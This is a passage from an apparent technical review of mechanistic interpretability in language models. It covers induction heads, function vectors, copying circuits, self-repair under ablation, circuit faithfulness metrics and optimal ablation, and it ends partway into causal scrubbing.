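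Ablation can provide evidence that a component matters while revealing little about how it works. Removing the bigram subnetwork ruined nearly everything the model wrote, which is compatible with many explanations of what those weights do. Predicting the effect of a specific change to an internal quantity is a more demanding test of an explanation. The digit edits had the predicted effect for many numbers, and the failures showed that the explanation had left out the head's preference for larger numbers. Simply removing the head would not have revealed this preference.

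A correct mechanism may explain only part of what a component does, so it also has to be checked on ordinary text. The successor head, for example, also helps predict acronyms. Explanations of factual recall are less developed. Researchers can change a model's answer by restoring or blocking the layers involved, but none of the methods above would let them read from the weights which facts the model has stored wrongly.

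## Tracing in-context learning

A model can't use stored statistics or facts to predict a name that a novelist has just made up. If a story introduces a Mrs Dursley, the model can predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" only by using the earlier text. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the predictions improve as the text goes on even though the weights stay fixed. They first treated it as one ability with one likely mechanism, the induction head, but later experiments have repeatedly divided it into separate parts.

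### Two meanings and a score

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term "in-context learning". The broader use covers any decrease in loss over the course of a text, whatever the cause. The narrower use, also called few-shot learning, covers learning a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". The prompt never mentions Cairo, so the model has to retrieve that fact from its weights, using the examples only to determine which fact is needed.

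The in-context learning score measures the broader kind. If Lₜ is the average loss at the t-th token of many texts, then

in-context learning score = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

By the 50th token, a model can usually identify the language and kind of document. The 500th is near the end of a 512-token context. A higher score here means that the longer context helps more, though some papers subtract in the opposite order. A score of 0.4 nats means that the right token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

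The chain-rule identity splits a prediction into the gains from revealing earlier tokens one at a time. If the two positions differ only in how much text precedes them, the score equals the average total of these gains for tokens 50 to 499 places back, so it leaves out the gains from the nearest 49 tokens.

Because of this omission, models of very different sizes can get similar scores. Olsson and colleagues found that trained models score nearly the same whether they have two layers or 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over smaller ones within the first ten tokens. A model whose loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 and one whose loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0 both score 0.4, so the score doesn't measure how well a model uses context overall.

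### The induction circuit

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name appears near the start of a story. Forty tokens later, the text reaches "Mrs D", and the model has to predict "urs".

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | D | Mrs |
| 3 | urs | D |
| 4 | ley | urs |
| … | … | … |
| 41 | Mrs | (some other word) |
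| 42 | D | Mrs |

Two attention heads in different layers make the prediction together.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. This produces the last column of the table. The residual stream at position 3 now holds both "urs" and the information that "D" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 42 compares the current token, "D", with the record of the previous token at every earlier position. Position 3 matches, so the head attends there.
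3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

Once "urs" has appeared at position 43, the head attends to position 4 by the same steps and predicts "ley". The circuit can repeat whole passages this way.

The formula for attention scores shows why this takes two layers. Using the notation from one-layer models, suppose the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position. The stream at position j is then

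xⱼ = tⱼ · E + tⱼ₋₁ · E · OVprev

and the induction head's score for position j, apart from a constant factor, is

score(i, j) = xᵢ · QK · (tⱼ · E) + xᵢ · QK · (tⱼ₋₁ · E · OVprev)

The first term depends on the token at position j and the second on the token before it. An induction head relies on the second term, which is large when the current token matches tⱼ₋₁. A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply OVprev, so the second term is missing. Its heads could give "urs" a high score because it is "urs", but not because "D" came before it.

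With invented numbers, if the induction head puts 0.8 of its attention on "urs" and its copying table has an entry of 5 for that token, it adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to that token's logit. This raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.05, which lowers the loss on that token from 6.9 to 3.0 nats.

Unlike a bigram table, the circuit works for tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model cannot predict from stored pairs. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

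The definition refers to behaviour, so it can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the first head finds where the current token last occurred and the induction head attends to the next position.

### Induction heads and the falling loss

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They analysed 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The smallest models had one to six layers, some without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

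In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped early in training, from below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the otherwise smooth loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed neither the heads nor the jump.

The team also compared the model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* just before and just after the jump. The later model was much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley". An induction head should cause this mistake, so the example is more informative than a general improvement would be, though it is a single passage.

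Two changes that occur together may have a common cause. Perhaps models first learn to combine heads from different layers at this point, and induction is only one of several abilities that result. To test the connection, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. A head normally compares the current token with a key, a vector it computes from the stream at each earlier position. In the altered models, each head could blend a position's key with the one before:

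new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned in training. With these "smeared keys", position 3 can match a search for "D" without an earlier head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The induction hypothesis predicts this, but smeared keys also make it easier to learn any other pattern that depends on two adjacent tokens.

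Ablations provide the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also lowered the score, but attention and MLP layers can interact in ways that single-head ablations don't separate. There were no ablations of the large models. The compute needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, because larger models have more heads and each test takes more compute. Testing every head in the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as in the 13-million-parameter one.

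Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Responsible for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### When damage raises the score

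Removing most of the other heads in the small attention-only models raised the in-context learning score. Many tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from an earlier occurrence in the same text. If an ablation weakens the first kind of prediction, the second has more left to contribute, so the higher score doesn't show that those heads interfere with in-context learning.

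| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without a head that helps with ordinary prediction | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The damaged model is worse at both positions, but its loss increases more at the 50th token, where there is less earlier text to copy from. Anyone who uses the score to assess a component should therefore report the two losses separately. The opposite error is also possible when other heads compensate for the missing one.

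### Heads that do more than copy

The claim about large models depends partly on whether induction heads can do more than repeat text word for word. Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser version of the rule "A was followed by B, so predict B after A", in which the earlier pair only needs to resemble the present one. In their largest model, they found three heads that passed both tests on random tokens but also showed other behaviors.

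| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats names and phrases | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, the translating head attended to the earlier-language equivalents of the word that should come next, even where the word order differed. The head's low copying score fits the team's guess that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a word in the right language.

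The test for the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different number.

These examples make it plausible that one mechanism covers a wide range of behaviour. But the team selected these three heads for display, and the study does not measure how much any of them lowers the loss on ordinary text.

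### Function vectors

Plain induction gives the wrong answer to the prompt about capitals. The last token is a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by "Athens" and "Beijing", so an induction head would promote those. To answer "Cairo", the model needs to represent the task itself.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues found attention heads that seem to carry this information. Their search has three steps.

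1. Run the model on many example prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and record each head's average output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

The head's score is therefore

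p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head set to its average) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

and the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest scores. In models such as GPT-J, adding this vector to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task. For instance, a vector from antonym prompts can make it answer with opposites. The average comes from many prompts with different answers, so the vector cannot work by carrying one particular answer.

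*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from examples to other ways of specifying a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the search in the third step with a measure of how far a head's output differs from an approximation of its average behaviour. Of the ten heads this method chose, seven to ten were the same across different samples of prompts.

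A function vector does not explain how the model worked out the task from the examples. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced this earlier stage for five tasks in Gemma-2 2B. In the lower layers, the model builds a representation of each example that also includes information from earlier examples. It then combines these representations to identify the task.

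### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

Todd and colleagues had noticed that their function-vector heads attended to earlier answers much as induction heads would, but that some didn't do this on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

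This relationship could make an ablation study misleading, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice. They first removed the top-scoring 1% to 20% of heads of each kind. Removing either kind reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads reduced it more than removing induction heads. They then repeated the ablations on each kind while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did little more harm than removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads was still very harmful.

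This comparison favors function-vector heads, because the researchers select them for helping with few-shot tasks and then test them on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others. The result shows that the same heads help across tasks, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms that neither score detects.

Results for the in-context learning score were nearly the opposite. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. This explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study, which measured falling loss rather than few-shot accuracy.

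In the smallest models, neither ablation changed the score much more than removing random heads did, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear effect in their own small models. Their ablations also removed heads that had a second role, and the two sets of models differed in design and training data. The available evidence doesn't show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

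Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Pythia trains on roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, so this was after about 2.1 billion tokens, close to the start of the window in the 2022 study. Function-vector heads appeared much later, at around step 16,000, and kept getting stronger. Many of them had high induction scores early on that later declined, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

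The team suggested that induction is a simpler mechanism from which models develop the more useful one. They also considered that these heads may do both jobs all along, and that their induction scores fall only because other work takes up more of their attention. Observing heads during training cannot show whether induction is *necessary*, since one ability may come first merely because it is easier. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before strong function-vector heads did, so something other than strong function-vector heads must have produced the early improvement.

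Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One received ordinary training. The other, which they call HAPAX, received no training signal from any token that completed a pair already present in the context. The omitted positions are

{ j : (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some i < j }

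In a text that repeats "Mrs Dursley", the second "Mrs" counts towards the loss, but the "D", "urs" and "ley" that follow it do not. The model still reads these tokens and can use them to predict others.

The rule removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. This share is a rough upper limit on how often exact induction from a single matching token can predict the right token. It overstates what induction contributes because it includes pairs such as "of the" that the model could predict from stored bigrams.

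HAPAX also penalizes exact copying. Its rule omits from the loss any token that completes a pair that has already occurred, so on every remaining token, the continuation an induction head would copy is wrong. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences.

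HAPAX could still learn tasks from examples. The test set had 34 tasks, such as naming a capital, whose answers a model cannot simply extract from the question. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. The earlier preprint, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), lists accuracy on individual tasks after five examples.

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
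|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Capitalise a word | 79.1% | 62.2% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Musician to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

HAPAX did worst on tasks with a small set of possible answers, where an earlier example often contains the right one. Sahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer, and HAPAX won on 26 of 28 tasks. This probably overstates its advantage. If a task has only two labels, all five examples then have the wrong one, which misleads a model that copies. Copying helps in the original test and can hurt in the second, so the fairest comparison is on tasks with many possible answers, such as capitals, where HAPAX also does well.

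Function-vector heads still developed in HAPAX and mattered for few-shot learning. They therefore do not seem to need to pass through a stage as strong induction heads, even if many do in ordinary training. However, the experiment did not remove induction completely. One of the model's 128 heads still had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

Part of the remaining prefix matching may arise without any reward. When the team inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers, which still had random weights, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads seem biased towards prefix matching even before training, once information about previous tokens is available.

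The in-context learning score jumped during training in the ordinary model but got worse in HAPAX. When the team computed the score only from tokens that exact copying could not predict, both models improved gradually, with no jump and no significant difference between them. The sudden rise in the usual score thus reflects the model learning to copy exactly, while other uses of context develop slowly.

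In *Beyond Induction Heads*, simpler models that had to infer a task from examples learned to do so in several phases, each with its own circuit, whereas simple copying appears in a single step.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Even literal repetition has more than one mechanism. A person has to copy a string of random letters one at a time, but can copy a sentence by remembering what it means. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar distinction in four models with 6.9 to 8 billion parameters.

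They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". In a corrupted version, different random tokens replace the first half, which leaves nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the token just before the second "w" in the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt, and measured the probability of "ax".

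A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely, which the prompt already supplies. If "ax" becomes more likely one step later, the head has probably passed on the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. Heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token, as expected of induction heads, while heads that copy concepts tend to attend to the last token of the coming word, where the model has assembled the word's meaning. As a control, the team checked whether any head promoted random tokens further ahead. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names.

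The team then gave Llama-2-7B lists of ten words to copy or transform, and removed one kind of head at a time.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The first two rows form a double dissociation. The third row shows that copying ordinary words would have been a poor test, because either mechanism can copy them alone, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. The result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

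When 32 of its token heads were ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it was supposed to copy word for word. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Feucht and colleagues also compared concept heads with function-vector heads by moving outputs from one translation prompt to another. When they moved concept-head outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into one translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they moved function-vector-head outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Concept heads therefore supply the concept to translate, and function-vector heads supply the output language. The separation isn't complete, since in each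 of the two Llama models a single head ranks first on both measures.

In the later models, most of the heads that matter for translation are not the ones that matter for copying random tokens. This changes the interpretation of the translating head in the 2022 study, which Olsson and colleagues saw as an induction head with a more general use. Some heads do seem to copy both tokens and concepts.

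### Starting a task and continuing it

Recalling something from earlier in the text can also involve different mechanisms at successive tokens. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, studied this in a small transformer trained on sequences of points instead of words. A hidden matrix U, which rotates or reflects vectors in five dimensions, generates each sequence:

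xᵢ₊₁ = U xᵢ

Each text interleaves pieces of several sequences, and a label at the start of each piece identifies its sequence. Labels and matrices change from one text to the next, so the model has to learn both from the context. It cannot just copy an earlier value, because a resumed sequence continues with new points.

To predict the first point after a label, the model has to use the label. To predict the second, it can also use the first point, which reveals which sequence has resumed. The team tested in two ways whether the model relies on the label or the first point for this second prediction.

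First, they swapped the final label for one that belonged to another sequence. The error on the first point rose sharply, but later predictions were almost unaffected, so for those the model was identifying the sequence from the points and ignoring the label.

Next, they constructed the sequences so that all of them reached the same point just after the final label, which left only the label to distinguish them. With two sequences in the context, the error on the second point rose from about 0.01 to about 1.0, roughly as bad as always predicting zero. The model used the label to predict the first point but not the second, even though the label was then the only useful information.

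The two abilities also developed separately. Prediction of later points improved early in training, while prediction of the first point stayed poor until it improved abruptly after 15 to 25 million training examples. The team searched for the connections each prediction needs and found completely distinct circuits for the first and second points.

The model has only 2.4 million parameters and was trained on an artificial task, but the team saw a similar gap in checkpoints of the language model OLMo when it translated from examples. OLMo learned to predict the second token of a translation well before it learned to predict the first. This difference in timing does not show that the circuits are separate in OLMo too. Still, many circuit studies measure only the first token of an answer, so they may be studying a different mechanism from the one that produces the rest.

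### A task that copying can solve

Induction heads still matter in large models when repetition is enough to solve the task. In the 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, researchers ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B while it read a random walk on a four-by-four grid of words, such as "apple" and "bird". Each step of the walk goes to a neighbouring word. After 1,400 tokens, the model gives valid next words a total probability of about 0.90.

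Park and colleagues (not the group behind *Thinking Sparks!*) had found that the model's internal vectors for the 16 words come to form a grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations into this grid and uses it to predict the next word. Induction offers a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" before must be its neighbour, so predicting that word again always gives a valid answer.

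The researchers ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how they attend on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

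Choosing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20, so removing the previous-token heads eliminates most of what the model learned. Removing random heads, as a control for damage from zeroing itself, had little effect.

Accuracy still rose as the walk went on when the top induction heads were ablated, but it levelled off when the top previous-token heads were ablated. The circuit predicts this difference, since previous-token heads supply information to all the induction heads, including any that the first ablation missed.

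The internal grid disappeared when the researchers removed the previous-token heads but not when they removed the induction heads, so it may be a side effect of the first step of the circuit. To check that this was possible, they gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this produced a grid. In the model, however, the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, which the simple version does not explain.

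This result is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy. Recalling earlier pairs is enough to solve the grid task, but it can't supply an answer that isn't in those pairs, such as the capital of Egypt.

### What remains of the 2022 thesis

The induction circuit is well established. Researchers can read it from the weights of small models, and ablations in a model with 8 billion parameters have the expected effects. In 2022, the evidence that the circuit causes the sudden jump in the in-context learning score was only correlational for larger models. That evidence is now stronger, because removing the incentive to copy in a billion-parameter model also eliminated the jump.

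The claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models doesn't hold for few-shot learning. Removing induction heads does little damage if researchers spare the ones that also carry task information, and models can learn to use examples even when their induction is much weaker. The exception is tasks where the right label appears among the examples, because the model can then copy the answer.

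If in-context learning means falling loss, the claim is still plausible but unproven. Repeated pairs are common enough to account for most of the score, and removing induction heads lowers it in most of the models tested. But none of these studies reports how much of the 0.4 nats a large model would lose without induction heads. The score also leaves out the early context, where large models gain most of their advantage over smaller ones.

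The idea of a looser kind of induction still holds in a modified form. Concept heads fit it well, since they find a matching place earlier in the text and carry forward what comes next. However, they are mostly separate from the heads that copy random tokens, so a decomposition that counts both as one mechanism would give wrong predictions about the effect of removing either.

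## Measuring how much the parts explain together

Suppose a researcher has traced several mechanisms in one model, such as a set of bigram weights, an induction circuit and some successor heads, and has measured how much the loss rises when each one is removed. The sum of those increases is usually the wrong measure of how much the mechanisms explain together, and it can be too low or too high.

### Why the effects don't add up

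Two parts of a model, A and B, both contribute to one prediction. The table gives invented losses, in nats, for three ways they could depend on each other.

| Parts left working | Either is enough | It takes both | Each does half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| B only | 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Neither | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

In every column, the two parts together lower the loss by 5 nats. If either part is enough on its own, removing only A or only B changes nothing, but removing both raises the loss by 5 nats. A researcher who removed one part at a time and added up the effects would get zero. If both parts are needed, removing either one raises the loss by 5 nats, and the sum is 10. The sum is correct only when each part's effect doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

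These three cases occur in real models. Llama-2-7B can copy English words with either its token heads or its concept heads, whereas an induction head doesn't work without the previous-token head that feeds it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the cases OR, AND and ADDER gates, and attributes most incomplete circuits to OR gates, because standard searches often find only some of their inputs. It proposes combining two kinds of experiment. Removing one part from a working model detects A and B when both are needed, but misses them when either is enough. Restoring one part to a model that has lost both does the reverse.

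With all four losses, we can calculate how far the pair departs from simple addition:

interaction = [L(neither) − L(both)] − [L(neither) − L(A only)] − [L(neither) − L(B only)]

This is −5 if either part is enough, +5 if both are needed, and zero if each contributes half. Nobody can measure every interaction in a real model, since even GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit so that it always adds up, by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. But it gives A and B 2.5 nats each in all three columns, so a researcher can't predict the effect of an ablation from it alone.

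Parts can seem redundant only because their effects add up in the logits and not in the loss. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.001 without parts A and B, and each part adds 10 to its logit. Removing one part then raises the loss by only 0.04 nats, while removing both raises it by 6.9. Measuring both the logit and the loss distinguishes this case from redundancy that also appears in the logits.

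The only reliable way to measure how much the mechanisms explain together is to test them all at once. The researcher keeps every part that the explanation names, ablates everything else, and measures the loss of the resulting model.

### Back-up and copy suppression

The indirect object circuit has heads that take over when the main copying heads are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes this pattern more generally, with other heads becoming more important when one set is ablated. As a result, a part's direct contribution to the logits correlates with the damage from ablating it much less than one would expect.

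Back-up heads are hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. The eight known back-up heads outranked randomly chosen other heads only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 94% when the paper instead ranked heads by how much each one's effect grew after the three main copying heads were removed.

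Some apparent back-up comes from parts that normally lower a prediction. McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that one head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whichever token the model is predicting by copying, a behavior they call copy suppression. Suppose the copying heads add 4 to the logit of "Mary" and the suppressing head subtracts a quarter of that, leaving 3. Removing the copying heads leaves nothing to suppress, so both contributions disappear and the logit falls by 3 instead of 4, even though no new mechanism has switched on to make up the difference.

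Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair works this way. They gave four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a statement and asked whether it was true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer, and varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

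contribution = own + γλ

A unit with a negative γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, pushes against the signal and pushes less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines, fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution should instead stay flat and then rise. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all as counterweights.

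This explanation is attractive because it would let researchers predict self-repair from the intact model. However, the evidence for it comes from a single answer token per prompt, and in the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues tested only units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on general text and found that self-repair was imperfect and noisy. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing a head changes the number by which the model divides the stream. Another part came from a few neurons that erase earlier outputs, and these neurons differed between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of their effect to normalisation. Both estimates may be right, since reversing a signal need not shrink the stream as removing a whole head can.

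Back-up and the release of suppression can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The back-up response grew with each removal, while copy suppression weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the later heads released copy suppression but did not produce the back-up response, so the back-up response must depend on something in between. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that suppressing heads emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models of different sizes.

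### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by three criteria that many later studies have adopted. Let F(S) be the model's score when only the parts in the set S work normally, let M be the set of all parts, and let C be the set of parts in the circuit.

- A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if, for every set K of its parts, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
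- It is minimal if, for every part v, there is some set K such that removing v from "C without K" changes the score a lot.

Suppose either of two parts, A or B, is enough for the model to make its prediction, and a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A. The circuit is faithful because it predicts as well as the full model. It isn't complete, because removing A ruins the circuit's prediction but not the full model's. Adding B makes it complete. Removing B alone then changes nothing, so the definition of minimality allows other parts to be removed first. With A gone, removing B worsens the prediction by 5 nats, so B belongs in the circuit.

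Completeness is the most demanding criterion because it must hold for every subset of the circuit's heads, and a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only search for subsets that fail it, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues did.

Faithfulness is easier to measure, but papers define it in different ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio:

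faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the difference between two logits, and "nothing" is the model with every part ablated. In the "Mary" example, a circuit with the copying heads but not the suppressing head scores 4/3, or 133%. That may satisfy someone who wants to know what helps the model answer correctly, but the circuit misdescribes the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, where higher is better, and its distance from 1, where zero is best, each averaged over circuits of many sizes. The distance is the relevant measure for explaining next-token prediction, because the aim is to reproduce the model, including the parts that lower its predictions.

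*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the examples and worse on the rest. Without the circuit, the rest of the model should give no information about how well the full model does on an example. Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers added at random.

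| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No superfluous connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict, and failing one shows only that a circuit is inexact, not how far off it is. All four circuits from trained models were still much better than random ones. In two of them, the team could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

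### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

Every score above depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. If we replace a layer's output on "Rome is in" with its output on "Paris is in", we delete the information about Rome, which is the effect we want to measure. We also insert the false information that the prompt is about Paris, which they call spoofing. Replacing the output with zero can cause spoofing too.

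Their solution is to replace the part's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the part always outputs a

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*, because any such replacement is a random choice among constants, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is a*. If zeros or random outputs do more damage than a*, the excess is therefore due to spoofing.

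The excess is large. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as replacing the part's output with its output on a random other prompt, and 11% as much as replacing it with zeros. Using zeros would therefore overstate the importance of a typical part about ninefold.

The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson compared the published indirect object circuit with the best circuits an automated search could find. With other ablations, the search found smaller circuits that did 84% to 85% less damage than the published one, which therefore looked poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Repeating causal tracing with optimal ablation in GPT-2 XL also showed more clearly where factual recall happens. Restoring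 attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. When the researchers had hidden the subject with random noise instead, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%.

A drawback of optimal ablation for next-token prediction is that the constants can supply token frequencies that no part of the circuit computes. If every part outputs its best constant, the model makes the same prediction everywhere, and the best such prediction is each token's overall frequency. The method is still valid, but the explanation has to either count the constants as part of what it uses or start from a baseline that already includes token frequencies.

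### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether a part matters, but an explanation usually also includes a claim about what information the part carries. Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing to test such claims, and describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method replaces each part's output with its output on a different text, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right.

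The induction circuit described earlier predicts "urs" after "Mrs D". According to the explanation, the previous-token head records only "D", the induction head copies only "urs", and nothing else in the model matters for this prediction. A simplified version of the test has four steps.

1. Replace the previous-token head's output at the first "urs" with its output from another text, at a position where the token before is also "D".
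2. Replace what the induction head copies with what it copies in another text where that token is also "urs".
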